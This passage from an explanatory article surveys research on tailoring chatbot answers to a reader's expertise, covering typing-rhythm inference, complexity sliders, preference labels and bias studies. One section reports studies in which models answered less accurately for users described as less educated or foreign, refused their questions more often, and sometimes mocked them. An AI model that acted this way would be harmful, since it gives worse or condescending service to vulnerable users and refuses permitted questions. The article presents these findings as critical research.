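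One setting usually changes several things at once. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5, higher verbosity gave longer code with more explanation in it, and low verbosity gave shorter code with little commentary. That suits someone who wants the two-line fix or the full lesson, but not someone who wants a short, deep answer like Batchelder's six words. That reader would do better to type a request such as "give me the fix and one sentence on the cause".

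A saved setting can also go out of date quickly. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), students changed their ratings of their own expertise within a single session, raising them as they learned and lowering them when they met something unfamiliar. Even people who state their level truthfully can get an answer that doesn't suit them. A programmer with ten years' experience in other languages might reasonably choose "expert" and then get an explanation that assumes the one fact about Python they don't know.

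### Inferring the reader's level

Park and colleagues tried to spare users from having to state their level of expertise. They recruited 40 students of chemistry, computer science and business, who used a chatbot to research a task in each of the three subjects. For each of their 1,270 questions, the students rated their own expertise on five levels from novice to expert. They also rated two answers, one ordinary and one written for a particular level, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ordinary answers averaged 3.71 and the tailored ones 4.36.

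According to the paper's description of the experiment, the tailored answers that produced this gain used levels the students reported. So the gain is evidence that telling a chatbot your level helps, but the experiment didn't test whether a system can infer it. The abstract nevertheless credits the gain to the whole system, and a caption describes the levels as predicted.

The inference uses both wording and typing rhythm. Software records when each key goes down and comes up, and summarises the timing word by word. GPT-4.1 then gets the question, the timing and ten other questions from the same student, labelled with the levels the student reported. The idea is that people type technical terms faster and more evenly when they know them well. For example, a self-described expert asked the chatbot for all the information it had on two methods of scheduling tasks on a computer. GPT-4.1 guessed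 "novice" from the wording alone, because the request was so broad, but guessed "expert" when it also had the typing data.

On average, the guesses were 0.40 levels away from students' own ratings, compared with 0.49 for wording alone and 0.79 for typing alone. The best rival method was off by 1.16 levels, so Park and colleagues report a 66% reduction in error. But about half of the students' ratings were "novice", so a program that always guessed "novice" would have been off by only about 0.95. Much of the system's advantage may come from the ten labelled examples, which show how a student usually rates themselves. Its guesses were worse when the examples came from other students, as they would for a new user with no labelled examples of their own.

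In a follow-up that did test the inferred levels, sixteen of the students rated new answers to 522 of their old questions. Answers written for no particular level averaged 3.59, those for the reported level 4.01, and those for the inferred level 3.98. So the inferred levels worked about as well as the reported ones, at least for people the system already had examples from. But nobody rated answers written for the wrong level, so some of the gain could come from the extra instructions to the model rather than from matching the student's level.

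Park and colleagues warn that typing rhythm could help identify people, and that relying on it could disadvantage those with motor impairments or an unfamiliar keyboard. People who type in a second language may also pause over the English, and a system could mistake those pauses for not knowing Python.

Wording can be misleading too. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI assistant for a business platform that manages customer data. In 1,198 earlier questions, experts had used longer sentences and more of the platform's technical terms than intermediate users had. The researchers then asked people to answer two timed sets of eight certification questions with the assistant's help, and analysed the results of 13 participants.

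This time the novices looked like experts, because their questions to the assistant were about twice as long as the experts' and contained more technical terms (1.97 against 1.22). A language model also scored them as more expert (0.67 against 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 2). The novices had copied the exam questions, often word for word, although the researchers had asked them not to. Li and colleagues think the novices didn't know enough to break the problem down themselves.

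A system that relied on these signs could have given the novices short answers full of jargon. The experiment did not test this, because its assistant used levels based on each person's reported role and experience. But it seems plausible for programming, where people often paste in error messages and sentences from documentation. Someone who asks "Why does Python evaluate my mutable default at definition time?" may understand every word, or may have copied the phrase from a search result.

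Knowing the reader's level didn't settle how long an answer should be, since the same beginner may want a shorter answer before a deadline than afterwards. The adjusted assistant gave novices more examples and explanation. Participants as a whole found it slightly more helpful than the ordinary one but slightly harder to understand, and Li and colleagues suspect that its answers to novices were too long for a timed test. When four of the novices later compared answers with no time limit, they found the adjusted ones more helpful in 79% of comparisons and easier to understand in 86% (probably 11 and 12 out of 14).

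### Adjusting the answer afterwards

Readers who can adjust an answer don't have to describe themselves. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, built a chatbot with a slider that switches between five versions of an answer, from least to most complex. Sixteen people, mostly with scientific or technical backgrounds, used both this chatbot and an ordinary one to explore scientific topics they knew little about.

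Of the 16 people, 13 liked the slider's flexibility, but 10 thought its levels should differ more. With the ordinary chatbot, seven people typed requests for a particular level of complexity, including four who hadn't yet seen the slider.

Panigrahi and August then had models write five versions of an answer to each of 98 science questions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. The table shows how often each measure rose at all four steps from the simplest version to the most complex.

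| Model | Length | Jargon | Number of facts | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 87% | 46% | 33% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 43% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99% | 18% | 24% | 6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77% | 13% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 5% | 32% | 3% |

If jargon had gone up or down at random, it would have risen four times in a row for about 6% of the questions, so most of the models did better than chance. The task was also harder than it needed to be, since a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher can read much the same text. When the levels ran from child to expert, the best result for jargon rose to 80%, and the best for all three measures to 34%. Newer models may do better, but these were much more reliable at making an answer longer than at making it more advanced.

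The test is based on the assumption that a more complex answer should be longer. Twelve of the participants did want shorter text when they moved the slider down. Li and colleagues assumed the opposite, that novices want longer answers and experts shorter ones. Either assumption can be right, depending on the question. The simplest answer about the default list could be the two-line fix, because there is little to understand, or the step-by-step explanation, which requires little prior knowledge. A slider that ties length to complexity can't offer both, so separate controls for length and depth would be more useful.

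Readers also have to notice that they need a different version, and someone whose two-line fix works has no reason to touch the slider.

### Training on labels with more information

Developers can also change what the model learns by recording more than which answer people preferred, such as features of each answer. In SteerLM, a method Nvidia researchers published in 2023, people score answers on qualities like helpfulness and verbosity. The model learns to write answers that match given scores, and a user can then ask for high helpfulness and low verbosity.

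This works without any information about the labeler, but the scores can still depend on the reader the labeler has in mind. On Nvidia's later verbosity scale, for example, a labeler who imagines an expert might give the step-by-step explanation a 5, while one who imagines a beginner might give it a 3. Counting words would avoid this problem but wouldn't measure depth.

The other option is to record the labeler's group, so that the model can learn what novices and experts each prefer. In the crossing example from the previous section, 80% of novices and 30% of experts chose the long answer. If 20% of users are novices, giving everyone the short answer suits 60% of users. Giving novices the long answer and experts the short one would suit 72%. When most novices and most experts prefer the same answer, recording the group doesn't change which answer anyone gets.

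However, the chatbot has to identify which group each user belongs to. If it is equally good at recognising novices and experts, it must classify at least 73% of users correctly to suit as many of them as the single short default. Guessing at random would suit only 50%. These preferences are invented, but tailoring answers based on poor guesses can easily suit fewer users than giving everyone the same default.

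Nationality and first language are probably poor guides to the answer a reader wants, because people within each group vary so much. In the earlier example of two countries whose average preferred answer lengths differ by half a standard deviation, about 40% of people would be closer to the other country's average than to their own.

### How much people in one group differ

Group labels help less if the people in each group want very different things. *An LLM's Attempts to Adapt to Diverse Software Engineers' Problem-Solving Styles* (Anderson, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2025) studied 53 professional engineers at one large technology company. None had experience with COBOL, an old programming language that banks and governments still use, so all were novices at the task.

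Each engineer read Llama 3's explanations of three short COBOL programs. One explanation was ordinary, one was written for people who shared the engineer's problem-solving style, and one was written for people with the opposite style. The researchers studied five contrasts in style, such as following a process versus tinkering, but each engineer took part in only one, which left about five people on each side of a contrast.

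Anderson and colleagues counted a difference between average ratings if it was at least 10% of the scale. For the ordinary explanations, they found 38 such differences in 80 comparisons between people with opposite styles (16 questions for each of five contrasts). They took this as clear evidence that explanations need adapting. But in a group of five, one person can move the average by 10% of the scale. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of a fifth of the scale, chance alone would produce about 34 such differences.

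Adapting to learning style worked best. Engineers who liked to follow a process rated the explanation written for them higher than the ordinary one on 12 questions, and tinkerers rated theirs higher on 11. But the tinkerers also rated the process version higher on 10 questions. That version told readers what each section of the program was for. It may have been a better explanation for both groups, and so a better default.

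Some matched explanations did worse than the ordinary ones. For engineers who enjoy technology for its own sake, Llama 3 began one explanation with "A COBOL enthusiast, eh?" One of them replied, "I'm not a COBOL enthusiast". Overall, these engineers rated the matched explanations lower on nine questions. Matching also didn't help with the difference most closely related to answer length, which was between people who gather a lot of information before acting and people who act on the first promising piece. The first group rated their matched explanations lower overall than the ordinary ones.

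The researchers told Llama 3 about the user's attitudes and left it to infer what such a person would want. A request for a feature of the answer, such as "say what each section is for", leaves less room for caricature than a description of the reader does.

### When the reader's background changes the facts

Describing the reader to a model can also make its answers less accurate. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. In one test, the biographies differed in country and education but had similar language and the same hobbies. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly.

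| Description of the user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| Educated American | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Educated Iranian | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Less educated American | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama 3 did worse with any biography, even that of an educated American, so the extra text may have caused part of the drop. In another test, on common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users whose biographies were in non-native English.

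Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of those to less educated users.

In some of the printed answers, Claude seems to have misunderstood its role. One began with the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English" and went on as if Claude were the villager in the biography. The biographies made this more likely because some were, as the researchers acknowledge, close to caricature. Real users rarely introduce themselves before asking a science question, but chatbots that store personal details from earlier conversations may have similar information about them.

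Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that preference labels may contribute to the problem, because labelers who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. If so, training a separate model on novices' labels could give novices more of the errors they can't detect.

The March 2026 version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' paper still covers three models, and those in the original experiments are long out of date. Evidence from newer models suggests smaller effects. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3's accuracy on the same questions about misconceptions varied by up to 3.8% with the user's stated identity. It also reports that the facts represented inside the model stayed much the same, so the identity seemed to affect which answer the model gave rather than the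 information it contained.

People can also get worse answers without saying anything about themselves. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 openly available models English prompts that varied in fluency. They scored each prompt from 1 to 4 on five aspects of writing, such as vocabulary and spelling. With each extra point on an aspect, answer quality was generally 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, answers from a model ten times larger were about 0.21 points better.

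Those effects are small for any one aspect but could add up for someone who struggles with several. They partly reflect content rather than language, because one aspect was how well the prompt developed its ideas, and a vaguer request naturally gets a worse answer. Zhou and colleagues also left out programming, where a short question and a piece of broken code may be clear enough however weak the writer's English is.

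Recent models still draw conclusions about people from how they write. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on guessing an author's age. Several treated formality as a clue to who wrote the text. On the one item designed to make formality misleading, the models it misled most reported confidence of 73% to 88%. One item is weak evidence, but a chatbot this sure of a wrong guess about a reader is unlikely to check by asking.

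*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit descriptions as cues to a person's background, and found that different cues to the same group could lead to different conclusions about bias. A model that passes a bias test with explicit descriptions could therefore still treat people differently because of their dialect.

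*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* proposes a system that removes irrelevant details about the user, works out the content of the answer, and only then adapts the style. For the default-list question, it would find the cause and the fix before considering who asked. Developers could check that every version of the code passes the same test.

Explanation depth is harder to separate in this way, because leaving out a fact is a matter of style only if the reader already knows it.
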